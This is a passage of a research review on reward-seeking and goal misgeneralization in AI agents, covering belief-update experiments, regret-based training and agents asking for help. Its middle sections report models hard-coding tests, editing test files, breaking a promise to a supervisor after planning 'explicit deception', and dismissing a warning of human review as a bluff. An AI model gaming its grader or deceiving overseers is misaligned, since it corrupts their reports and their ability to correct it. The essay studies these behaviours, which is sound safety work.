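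Semantic drift fits this account, since a model that trusts the test has to reinterpret the problem. Hard coding fits it less well, because hardly any reading of a problem calls for an exception for one test input. Hard coding made up 435 of the trained Qwen3's 855 bad revisions. These revisions don't rule the account out, since a programmer who can't explain a failing test might add an exception because the client insists that every test pass.

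A low score on the real task is also weak evidence that an agent has taken the feedback signal as its goal. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds that report one reward and keep a separate hidden score for what the designers want. The prompts stated no goal. In Boat Race, where the aim is to complete laps of a circuit, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single rewarded tile and earned an average observed reward of only 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.1. An agent trying to maximize observed reward should have completed laps too, even though GPT-5-mini's behavior looks like pursuit of the signal.

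Çağatan and Zhao also told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that its goal was to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so much of its failure came from not knowing the goal. They conclude that ambiguity isn't the main problem, because the model still scored far below the 48.4 that the Thinking model reached without being told the goal. But these are different models, so the remaining gap could reflect a difference in ability.

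A decisive experiment would have to separate what the model thinks people want from what it thinks earns approval. Let W be what the user or designer wants, and G what the feedback rewards. An agent that uses G only as evidence about W has no further use for it once it is certain of W, so

P(a | W, G) = P(a | W).

If an agent's goal is approval, its action a depends on what the grader rewards (G), even when the agent knows what people want (W) and W is fixed. Researchers can test for this by giving an agent that already knows W new information about G and checking whether its behaviour changes.

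### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran an experiment close to this one. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measure this by changing those beliefs and seeing how much its behaviour changes.

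Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader prefers one style of code and then adopts it, the model may have inferred that users prefer it as well. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Their method therefore sets the grader against another party:

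1. Choose a feature f with a clear opposite, such as single or double quotation marks in code.
2. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, describing a world in which the grader prefers f and another party prefers the opposite. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate them.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
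4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they produce f.

If G is the grader, D the other party and R the rate of f, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model may treat an odd claim in its prompt as false or as part of a test.

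They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear in short programming tasks, but results were mixed in some other tasks.

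The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

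Training that led models to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded two models for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results are hard to explain as inference about what people want, because the documents stated what the other party wanted. They aren't quite decisive, though, because the method reverses both preferences at once. The gap therefore measures whose preference counts for more, and part of the late checkpoint's fall to 9% could come from something other than the grader. A cleaner experiment would state in both copies that the leadership wants honesty and change only what the grader rewards.

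A model might also assume that organisations reward what they really want, and so treat the grader as better evidence of their goals than a stated policy. At least one transcript counts against this explanation. The late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and described its plan as "explicit deception" before carrying it out. Højmark and colleagues selected this example, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

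The evidence of an increase during training comes from only one run, and fine-tuning on documents may change more than the intended beliefs. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

### What a model's reasoning about reward shows

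Models sometimes write openly about their graders, and researchers disagree about how to interpret this. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test of checkpoints from the same kind of o3 training. The prompt gives a direct instruction but also contains a field indicating that an odd number would earn more reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint over the instruction more often than the early one or the released o3 did, even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language.

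The first of two innocent explanations the post considers is that the hint is so conspicuous that the model assumes it must use it. But the model didn't follow the hint when the field had a name like "cost" or "loss", and over training it increasingly did when the name was "score" or "grade". This rules out blind use of any hint, though a model trying to work out what the prompt's writer wants would also treat "reward" and "cost" differently.

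The second explanation, for which the evidence is better, is that the model is confused about what the writer wants. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. A warning that a human would review its reasoning didn't stop it either. In some of these cases, the model argued that the threat of review was a bluff, so it may have doubted the prompt's other statements too. Experimenters can tell the model what they want but can't make it believe them, which is why Højmark and colleagues preferred to change beliefs through fine-tuning.

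One commenter argues that we would expect such an obvious hack from a model that just wants reward on the task in front of it, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would avoid exposing itself for so little gain. A researcher behind the post replies that "we can't tell what it is". The model's reasoning is often too convoluted to support one reading, and the model sometimes concludes that the developers intended the hack. Training also had not yet given the model any reason to think that being caught would have bad consequences. The reply is persuasive for the toy test, because a model with either motive could follow the hint.

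Reasoning about a grader is also different from obeying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's summary of its work with Apollo, points out that a model can think about how it is being overseen and then act on other values. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing that belief down.

Højmark and colleagues' results don't settle the models' motive either. In a follow-up, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team suggest that current models mostly want the grader's approval for its own sake, but say all their results also fit models that want it as a means to something else. To distinguish the two, they propose changing a model's beliefs about whether its graders have any power over its long-term goals. A model that wants approval only as a means should stop trying to please graders it believes can't affect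 those goals, while one that wants approval for its own sake should behave the same. The distinction matters for predicting how a model behaves without a grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also warns that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible and carry different risks.

The follow-up also argues that reward-seeking will be hard to train away, because no reward can teach a model not to try for high reward. The success of training on wrong tests is consistent with this, because that training worked by showing the models one set of tests and rewarding them on another. The visible tests could be wrong while the hidden tests stayed right, so trusting the visible tests reduced the models' reward. A model that pursues the approval of whatever is scoring it would also have learned to distrust the visible tests, and would have earned just as much reward.

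## Rare tasks that tell objectives apart, and changes at deployment

Qwen3 learned not to rely on wrong tests because part of its training gave it less reward when it did. If training contains few such cases, agents pursuing two different objectives can earn almost the same reward in training and very different rewards later.

The agent's inference can fail at deployment in two ways. Tasks may occur in different proportions than in training, so the agent's prior is wrong but still includes the true task. Or the true task may be one that never appeared in training.

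### Familiar tasks in new proportions

Suppose the yellow-cube agent is deployed with users who mostly want cubes, so cubes are rewarded in 90% of lifetimes and yellow objects in 10%, the reverse of training. The first episode looks the same as in training, so the agent still goes to the ball first. If it sees its rewards, it is right from the start in 10% of lifetimes and loses one episode in the other 90%, averaging 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1 out of 5. If it doesn't see its rewards, it takes the ball in all five episodes and averages 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

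An agent trained on the new proportions would average 4.9 with visible rewards and 4.5 without them. The wrong prior therefore lowers the average by 0.8 when rewards are visible and by 4 when they are not. In this example, an ideal agent that sees its rewards makes at most one mistake per lifetime, even if its prior heavily favors one rule, as long as it gives the other some weight.

That protection disappears if the true task lies outside the prior. Suppose a user wants whichever object is nearer the window, and the objects swap places between episodes. The ball earns 1 in one episode and 0 in the next, which contradicts both of the rules the agent knows. Further episodes can't lead it to the window rule, because no evidence can raise the probability of a rule whose prior is zero. Its behaviour then depends on how its network generalises. It might keep choosing the object that was right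 in the previous episode, and so be wrong each time. An agent trained on a huge variety of tasks might handle this one, as Raventós and colleagues' transformers handled new regression problems, but its training frequencies don't guarantee this.

### What a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on the cost of a wrong prior in bandit problems. Let H be the number of choices in a lifetime and B the largest possible gap between the average payouts of the best and worst machines. Let TV be the total variation distance between the true prior and the agent's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks. For an agent that uses posterior sampling, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

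2H² · TV · B.

The proof compares two copies of the agent, one with each prior, on the same tasks. Given the same history, their posteriors differ on average by at most twice the total variation distance (TV) between the priors. So the chance that they choose differently is at most 2 · TV at each step, and at most 2H · TV over the lifetime. If they diverge, their rewards differ by at most HB, and multiplying this by the lifetime chance of diverging gives the bound.

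For the reversed yellow-cube frequencies, TV is 0.8 and the bound is 2 × 25 × 0.8 = 40, although the agent can't lose more than 5. A posterior sampler loses 0.64, dropping from 4.82 to 4.18. The bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H), which is 0.1 here. If TV is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.5. The factor of H² can't be removed in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems, with far more machines than pulls, in which the loss is about H² · TV / 2.

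Their guarantee covers algorithms whose choices change gradually as the posterior changes. They point out that it can't cover every Bayesian algorithm. For example, an algorithm might always play a certain machine if its prior gives that machine any chance of being best. A tiny change in the prior could then change its behaviour completely.

An ideal RL² agent can also switch actions abruptly when the odds pass the point where two actions are equally good, but its loss from a change in task proportions is bounded. The average reward of any fixed policy is a weighted sum over tasks. If the reward at each step is between 0 and B, changing the weights by TV changes that sum by at most HB · TV. This bound applies to both the agent's policy and the best policy for the new proportions, so the agent falls short of the best policy by at most 2HB · TV. In the yellow-cube task, that is 0.1 for priors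 that differ by 1%. Small errors in the task frequencies therefore reduce this agent's average reward only slightly, even when it sees no rewards, and only large errors can cause large losses.

Over a very long lifetime, a Bayesian agent may need only a "grain of truth", a prior that gives the true task some probability, however small. Simchowitz and colleagues consider this of little help when lifetimes are short. For instance, a news website may have only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves. A long lifetime also doesn't help an agent that gets no further evidence.

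Designers can also estimate the new prior from the tasks people bring. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this with six slot machines in two groups with related payouts, and ten pulls per lifetime. After 5,000 lifetimes of exploration, an algorithm that estimated both the average payouts and the relationships between them did about as well as one given the correct prior from the start. An algorithm that estimated only the averages levelled off well below that. These results exclude the reward lost while exploring, and the method requires observed rewards.

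### Changes the agent causes itself

In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike argues that an agent can cause the change in its situations that makes it fail. It has an incentive to make high-reward situations more common, because doing so earns it more reward. The standard example is a recommender system that raises engagement by shifting a platform's user base towards people who are naturally more engaged. Leike's own example is the language model that plays board games from written rules. If it uses toxic language, its users may leave, and those who replace them may prefer games whose win conditions it misunderstands.

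Shah and colleagues produced a shift of this kind in a 10 × 10 grid world that holds up to ten trees. The agent earns 1 for each tree it chops down. When n trees are standing and n is less than ten, a new tree appears at each step with probability

max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

This is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one tree, and one in a million with none. The grid never resets and the agent never stops learning, so its training data are everything it has experienced so far.

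At first the agent was so bad at chopping that the grid usually had ten trees. Chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became competent, it cleared the trees from most of the 256 copies of the grid it was working in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. It eventually learned to chop only when there were seven or more trees. In another version, where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, it never recovered.

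Shah and colleagues classify this as goal misgeneralization, though ignorance could explain it equally well. An agent that had rarely seen a sparse grid couldn't know how slowly trees return there, so it may have been pursuing long-term reward without understanding the consequences well. Either way, the agent's competence created the situation in which the two objectives differ. Similarly, the agents that collected too many shields had destroyed the monsters that made shields useful.

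Leike's remedy, retraining with a reward that people trust on the new tasks, requires detecting that the tasks have changed and exploring safely where mistakes could do serious harm. If the agent changes its tasks faster than people update a reward model based on their feedback, retraining can make the agent better at earning a reward that is no longer right. Retraining would also come too late to save the forest that can't grow back.

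### Why average reward can hide the wrong goal

Designers can try to prevent the problem before deployment by including tasks that distinguish the objectives. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out what happens when such tasks are rare. They call each possible configuration of an environment a level, so in their mouse example a level is one maze with one position for the cheese.

Let R be the intended objective and R̃ a proxy, such as reaching the corner. As before, a level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible return under R. The definition uses "at least one" because several policies may be optimal for R̃. If walls cut off the corner, for instance, no policy can reach it, so every policy is optimal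 for R̃, whether or not it finds the cheese.

Suppose a share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, while at deployment the C-distinguishing share is β, which is larger. Put returns on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 is then:

*If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training could stop at is optimal for the proxy at deployment and falls more than βC short of the best average return under the intended objective.*

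The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and loses more than C in every C-distinguishing level. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. At deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that it is likely. Many other policies also come within ε of the best, and the network's biases help determine which one training finds. The point α = ε is also not a safety threshold, because if pursuing the proxy adds at most 0.1 to the loss in each distinguishing level, instead of 1, such levels can make up ten times as much of the training and still leave the average loss within ε.

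The same arithmetic applies to an agent's ability to adapt. Suppose the cube rule had applied in only 1% of the yellow-cube agent's training lifetimes. An agent that always takes the ball, whatever its rewards, would average 4.95, while one that switches to the cube after a reward of 0 would average 4.99. Training could easily stop before closing this gap of less than 1%. If 90% of lifetimes after training then followed the cube rule, the agent that never switches would average 0.5, even though it can observe its rewards, and the agent that switches would average 4.1.

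### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Write V(π; θ) for the expected return of policy π in level θ under the intended objective. The policy's regret in that level is

G(π; θ) = maxπ′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

An imagined adversary sees the policy and picks the mix of levels on which its average regret is highest. Training looks for the policy that makes this worst case as small as possible. Theorem 2 is:

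*Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best average return at deployment, whatever the mix of levels.*

The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mix, including the one at deployment, and this bound doesn't depend on the share α. If the adversary finds a mix only within δ of the worst, the bound weakens to ε + δ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must satisfy this worst-case criterion.

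Theorem 2 follows almost directly from the definition of regret, and its ε is much harder to achieve than the ε in Theorem 1. An agent that is within 1% of the best on average can still fail completely in one level in a hundred, which a worst-case bound of 1% rules out. The method is appealing in practice because designers don't have to know what the proxy is. If the mouse ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, and a search for high regret should find them.

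Searching for levels with low reward would not work as well, because some levels are impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice on the levels where they earned least, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored levels in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The mice learned little from these unreachable levels and did badly even on ordinary ones. An impossible level has zero regret, because no policy can do better on it.

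### Mice, dishes and keys

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three families of 13 × 13 mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which training on a fixed mix of levels stopped producing the wrong goal.

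| Maze | Intended objective | Proxy | Distinguishing levels needed with a fixed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels. On the distinguishing levels they competently went to the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, which shows that they had the wrong goal rather than lacking skill. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels helped a lot in CoinRun, but the same share would not have been enough in two of these mazes.

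The researchers compared the fixed mix with two regret-based methods. One is a version of prioritised level replay, which helped to train AdA and draws on an archive of high-regret tasks. The other, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

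Both methods have to estimate regret because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the true maximum with a path-finding algorithm, which is possible only in simple worlds like these.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method taught agents the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did with fewer. ACCEL with the true maximum did so in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. This is probably because the adversary trained agents on distinguishing levels far more often than the fixed mix did.

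Training for longer on the fixed mix was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained on the fixed mix gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

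The regret-based methods failed in some cases too:

- **Too few examples.** Except for ACCEL with the true maximum, each method stopped working below some share of distinguishing levels. With none at all, the adversary had nothing to select. ACCEL could then produce the right goal only if the researchers let its edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.
- **Bad estimates of regret.** In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than the fixed mix. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely opens many chests by luck. Its best past score then understates what is possible, and the level seems to have little regret. ACCEL's freedom to edit levels seems to have led it further astray than plain replay.
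- **Blind spots.** The researchers moved the cheese around a single maze and found that some agents that did well in most positions still missed it in others.

Inductive bias also affects these results. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input normally contains six identical copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When the researchers reduced the six copies to one, even the fixed mix worked fairly well with small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding copies made agents trained on the fixed mix much more likely to pursue the dish but had little effect on agents trained with the regret-based methods. The share of distinguishing levels a designer needs therefore depends on how prominent the proxy is in the network's input.

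None of these agents had a memory, so the experiments are evidence about goals that the outer loop trains into the weights. The experiments don't test whether regret-based training makes a meta-learned agent better at working out a new objective within a lifetime.

### Right rewards in rare places

Both theorems assume the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases, where designers have the least reason to check them.

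Regret-based training could make that kind of error worse. Suppose that in one level in 10,000, a faulty reward program rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. A mouse that goes to the cheese in that level has high regret under the faulty reward, so an adversary seeking high regret would select the level repeatedly, while a fixed mix of levels would rarely include it. The mouse can learn an exception for the faulty level if it looks different from the others. Otherwise, the fault could affect the mouse's behaviour in other levels.

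The designers must also be able to train on distinguishing levels, even if they can't name them in advance. A simulator that can place cheese anywhere meets this requirement, but if every cube in a collection of recorded tasks was yellow, reweighting the tasks can't produce a red one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that other approaches may then be necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

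### When the agent can't see which task it is in

A policy that sees its level can't misjudge which objective applies, provided it has learned the right response to each level. Meta-learned agents lack this advantage because the two kinds of yellow-cube lifetime begin with the same history, so no policy can choose correctly in both. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore above zero.

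Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for this case. Define the gap g as

g = (smallest possible worst-case regret) − (smallest possible average regret at deployment).

Both minimums are over policies that have only the information the agent has. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest that such policies can achieve, its average return at deployment is within ε + g of the best they could earn.

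The gap can be large. Suppose the yellow-cube agent sees no reward for any of its five choices between the ball and the cube, so its only evidence is the opening reward, which fits both rules. If it always takes the ball, its regret is 0 in a yellow lifetime and 5 in a cube lifetime. Its smallest possible worst-case regret is 2.5, which it achieves by choosing at random. At deployment with 90% yellow lifetimes, the smallest possible average regret is 0.5, so g is 2. The agent that minimises worst-case regret earns 2.5 there, 2 less than the best possible 4.5. If rewards are visible, this agent picks its first object at random and then follows the evidence, averaging 4.5 whatever the proportion of yellow lifetimes.

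| What training optimises | Rewards visible, same proportions | Rewards visible, reversed | No rewards, same proportions | No rewards, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case regret | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In this example, worst-case training protects the agent against a change in the proportions, but the agent earns less reward if they stay the same. In effect, the training replaces the 90:10 prior with an even one chosen by the adversary. It gives the agent no information about which objective a particular user has, so a user who wants cubes still has only an even chance of getting one on the first try.

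Irreducible regret can also keep an agent from learning other tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching it earns 1 and going the wrong way earns −1. The best policy for either maze earns 1, but an agent that has to guess averages 0, so its regret is always 1. The environment also contains ordinary mazes where the goal is visible and worth 0.9, so an agent that has learned nothing about them has a regret of at most 0.9.

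An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, which have nothing more to teach, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues propose repeating the contest in rounds:

1. Find a policy that minimises worst-case regret, and note which levels the adversary uses against it.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour for every history that could occur in those levels.
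3. Remove those levels and run the contest again, letting the agent change its behaviour only for other histories.
4. Continue until the adversary has used every level.

They prove that each round preserves the original worst-case guarantee and never increases the highest regret among the remaining levels. In their experiments with high irreducible regret, ordinary regret-based training stopped improving too early, while an algorithm based on these rounds continued to learn. Going through every level isn't feasible in a large environment, and they present the algorithm as a proof of concept.

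Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement like this to address the gap in their weaker theorem. It helps with levels that the agent can tell apart from the ambiguous ones, such as the ordinary mazes. It wouldn't help the yellow-cube agent, because both of its tasks are in the adversary's first selection. The first round would fix its opening choice at even odds, and later rounds couldn't change it.

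### Preparing for several sizes of change

Full worst-case training prepares an agent for any mix of the available tasks, which can be wasteful if the mix changes only slightly at deployment. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) instead train several meta-learned policies, each for a different amount of change, and choose among them after deployment.

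DiAMetR addresses the case where a robot learns to find goals quickly anywhere in its training region, but explores badly and fails to adapt when the goals come from a slightly larger region. The method starts with an ordinary RL²-style agent. It then fits a model to the training tasks and uses that model to generate new tasks close to them. Each additional policy trains against an adversary that can move the task distribution only a limited distance from the original, and the limit grows from one policy to the next.

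At deployment, choosing a policy becomes a bandit problem in which each trial runs one policy for a whole lifetime. Posterior sampling gradually settles on the policy that gets the most reward. Ajay and colleagues report that this approach helped under a wide range of changes in simulated robotics tasks.

They also analyse the cost of preparing for the wrong amount of change, using a simplified model. The agent explores at random until it ends an episode at the hidden goal, and returns there from then on. If exploration ends at a location with probability d, finding a goal there takes 1/d episodes on average, and this number counts as the regret. Most training goals lie in a small set of usual locations. Let e₁ be the real share of goals outside that set and e₂ the share the agent prepared for. The extra regret in the worst case is at least proportional to

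c + 1/c − 2, where c = √[(1/e₂ − 1) / (1/e₁ − 1)].

This is zero when the two shares match and grows as they move apart in either direction.

Suppose there are 100 locations, and 99% of training goals are in ten of them. If 25% of goals at deployment are in the other ninety, an agent trained only on the original mix needs about 107 episodes on average to find the goal, while one prepared for that change needs about 56. If the change never happens, the prepared agent needs about 28 episodes and the ordinary one about 17. Preparing for too little change therefore adds about 51 episodes, while preparing for too much adds about 12. Ajay and colleagues also show that preparation matters more when the training goals are more narrowly concentrated.

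DiAMetR can cover some tasks that ordinary training would miss, but only those its model can generate. A model fitted to worlds with only yellow cubes may never produce a task with a red one. The method also assumes that the change stays the same throughout deployment, and its bandit needs visible rewards over many lifetimes to find the right policy. If the agent is given a single task and the result is never scored, it uses whichever policy the bandit tries first.

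## Agents that notice ambiguity, act cautiously or ask

An agent that gets only one task, and no score on it, can't learn from its results that its prior is wrong. It could still avoid options it knows little about, or ask the user what they want. Ordinary meta-training doesn't favour caution for its own sake, and it favours asking only when asking raises the average reward across the training tasks, after subtracting any penalty for asking.

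### Known odds and unknown odds

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, as in roulette, from ambiguity, where they are not. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, borrow the example of being asked whether Cydophines are also Abordites before hearing a talk that might explain either word. A listener who answered "50%" would have no basis for that number.

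A Bayes-optimal agent treats both cases alike. It weights the reward in each possible task by that task's posterior probability and compares the averages, regardless of where the probabilities came from. The yellow-cube agent therefore relies on its 90% as it would on the known odds of a roulette wheel, even though the 90% reflects only how often each rule came up in training.

Choices between boxes of marbles distinguish the possible attitudes. The agent picks one of two boxes and receives the value of one marble drawn from it. White marbles are worth 0, green 1 and red −1. One box holds ten white marbles. The other holds either five green and five red marbles or ten blue marbles whose value is unknown.

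| Agent | White box or mixed box | White box or blue box |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, with −1, 0 and 1 equally likely for blue | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with the same prior | White | White |
| Ambiguity-averse but not risk-averse | Indifferent | White |

A risk-sensitive agent responds to the spread of the possible rewards as well as their average. In the simplest version, it values an option at its average reward plus β times the variance of that reward, so a negative β makes it risk-averse. An ambiguity-sensitive agent responds to not knowing the odds. One way to model this is to give the agent several priors and, if it is ambiguity-averse, have it value each option by the prior under which that option does worst.

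A single pessimistic prior can't explain ambiguity aversion. Suppose someone avoids a box with an unknown mix of red and green because they expect mostly red. If the colours swapped values, they should want that box. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments, people avoid the unknown box in both cases. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that some economists regard this as irrational, while others think it is no more rational to act confidently on an invented prior.

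### Training an agent to be cautious

Grau-Moya and colleagues produced both attitudes by changing the agent's experience in training. For risk sensitivity, they rigged its luck:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The training program draws several possible next states, using the environment's real probabilities.
3. It checks the value V that the agent currently gives each of these states.
4. It selects one with probability proportional to exp(βV), and the agent continues from there.

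With a negative β, bad outcomes happen more often than they should. For the mixed box with β = −0.5, if the program draws many candidates, a red marble comes up about 73% of the time instead of 50%, and the average payoff falls from 0 to −0.46. The formula of average plus β times variance gives a close estimate of −0.5. The white box has no variance, so rigging can't make it worse.

The researchers trained five agents for each setting. They tested them on choices between a box of white marbles and an uncertain box, using all 66 possible mixes of ten white, green and red marbles for the uncertain box. With β = −1, the agents took the white box most of the time, and as β rose they chose the uncertain box more often. The same happened when the agents had to learn the contents by drawing marbles over 20 steps.

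Ambiguity sensitivity required a way to detect unfamiliar situations:

1. Train 20 agents separately on boxes of white, green and red marbles, starting from different random weights.
2. Freeze them, and give a new "top policy" only the average and the spread of their value estimates for each action.
3. Train the top policy on boxes that also contain blue marbles, which the 20 agents have never seen.
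4. Test the whole system on yellow marbles, which are new to every part of it.

The 20 agents disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. The top policy avoided boxes with many yellow marbles if blue marbles gave a reward of −1 in training, and sought those boxes out if blue marbles gave a high reward. In a grid world where agents collected marbles, those with bad experience of one new colour picked up fewer marbles of the next new colour. They also collected slightly fewer of the good green marbles, because they had to walk around more obstacles.

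So the designers can teach caution, but the agent learns it from how earlier surprises turned out. The method also depends on disagreement between the 20 agents. Twenty yellow-cube agents trained on the same 90:10 mix would all value the ball at about 0.9, and a lifetime with a user who wants cubes would begin with a familiar episode, so the top policy would receive no sign of trouble. Shared biases can also hide a problem. Most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so a committee of them would have largely agreed on an objective that training had left ambiguous.

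### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the yellow-cube agent can't see its rewards in the five remaining episodes, but it can ask the user which rule applies. Asking reduces its total reward by 0.6, and the answer is always right. An agent that asks gets 5 − 0.6 = 4.4. Under the training odds, an agent that commits to the ball gets 4.5 on average, so a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't ask.

If 90% of users at deployment want cubes, committing to the ball earns an average of 0.5, while asking still earns 4.4. The agent loses 3.9 per lifetime by not asking and cannot detect the loss. It decides whether to ask using the same prior that may be wrong, so it is least likely to ask when it is confidently mistaken.

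Asking is worthwhile if the number of episodes left, multiplied by the probability that the favoured rule is wrong, exceeds the penalty for asking. With five episodes and a penalty of 0.6, the probability of being wrong has to be above 12%. A designer who used the cube rule in 13% of training lifetimes instead of 10% would get an agent that always asks. If the real share of cube users stayed at 10%, always asking would lower the average reward by 0.1 per lifetime, a small loss in exchange for protection against acting on the wrong rule.

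Risk aversion also makes an agent more likely to ask. Committing to the ball earns either 5 or 0, with a variance of 2.25, while asking earns 4.4 for certain. An agent with β = −0.5 values committing at about 3.4, so it asks. But if the cube rule had applied in only 1% of training lifetimes, the same agent would value committing at about 4.8 and wouldn't ask.

An ambiguity-averse agent that considered both the training odds and their reverse would ask, because committing to either object averages only 0.5 under one of those odds. An agent with regret-based training would also ask, because asking limits its regret to 0.6 under either rule. Both agents need someone to supply the possibility that cubes are common, or at least a set of tasks that includes cubes.

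### Asking an expert in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help improves CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. When an agent asked for help, an expert agent trained with coins in random places chose the next action. The researchers ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking, with no penalty for asking.

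In the first tests, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, as judged by one of five measures of uncertainty. With every measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and seldom when it met the coin in an unusual place.

The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which flags inputs unlike those in training. It did better, particularly when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. Yet asking at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than asking when unsure. Random questions probably helped because many came early in the level, before the agent made its mistake.

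To find out how much asking could improve, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. Both far outperformed all the other methods. The policy given the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the first agent's internal features called more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins were.

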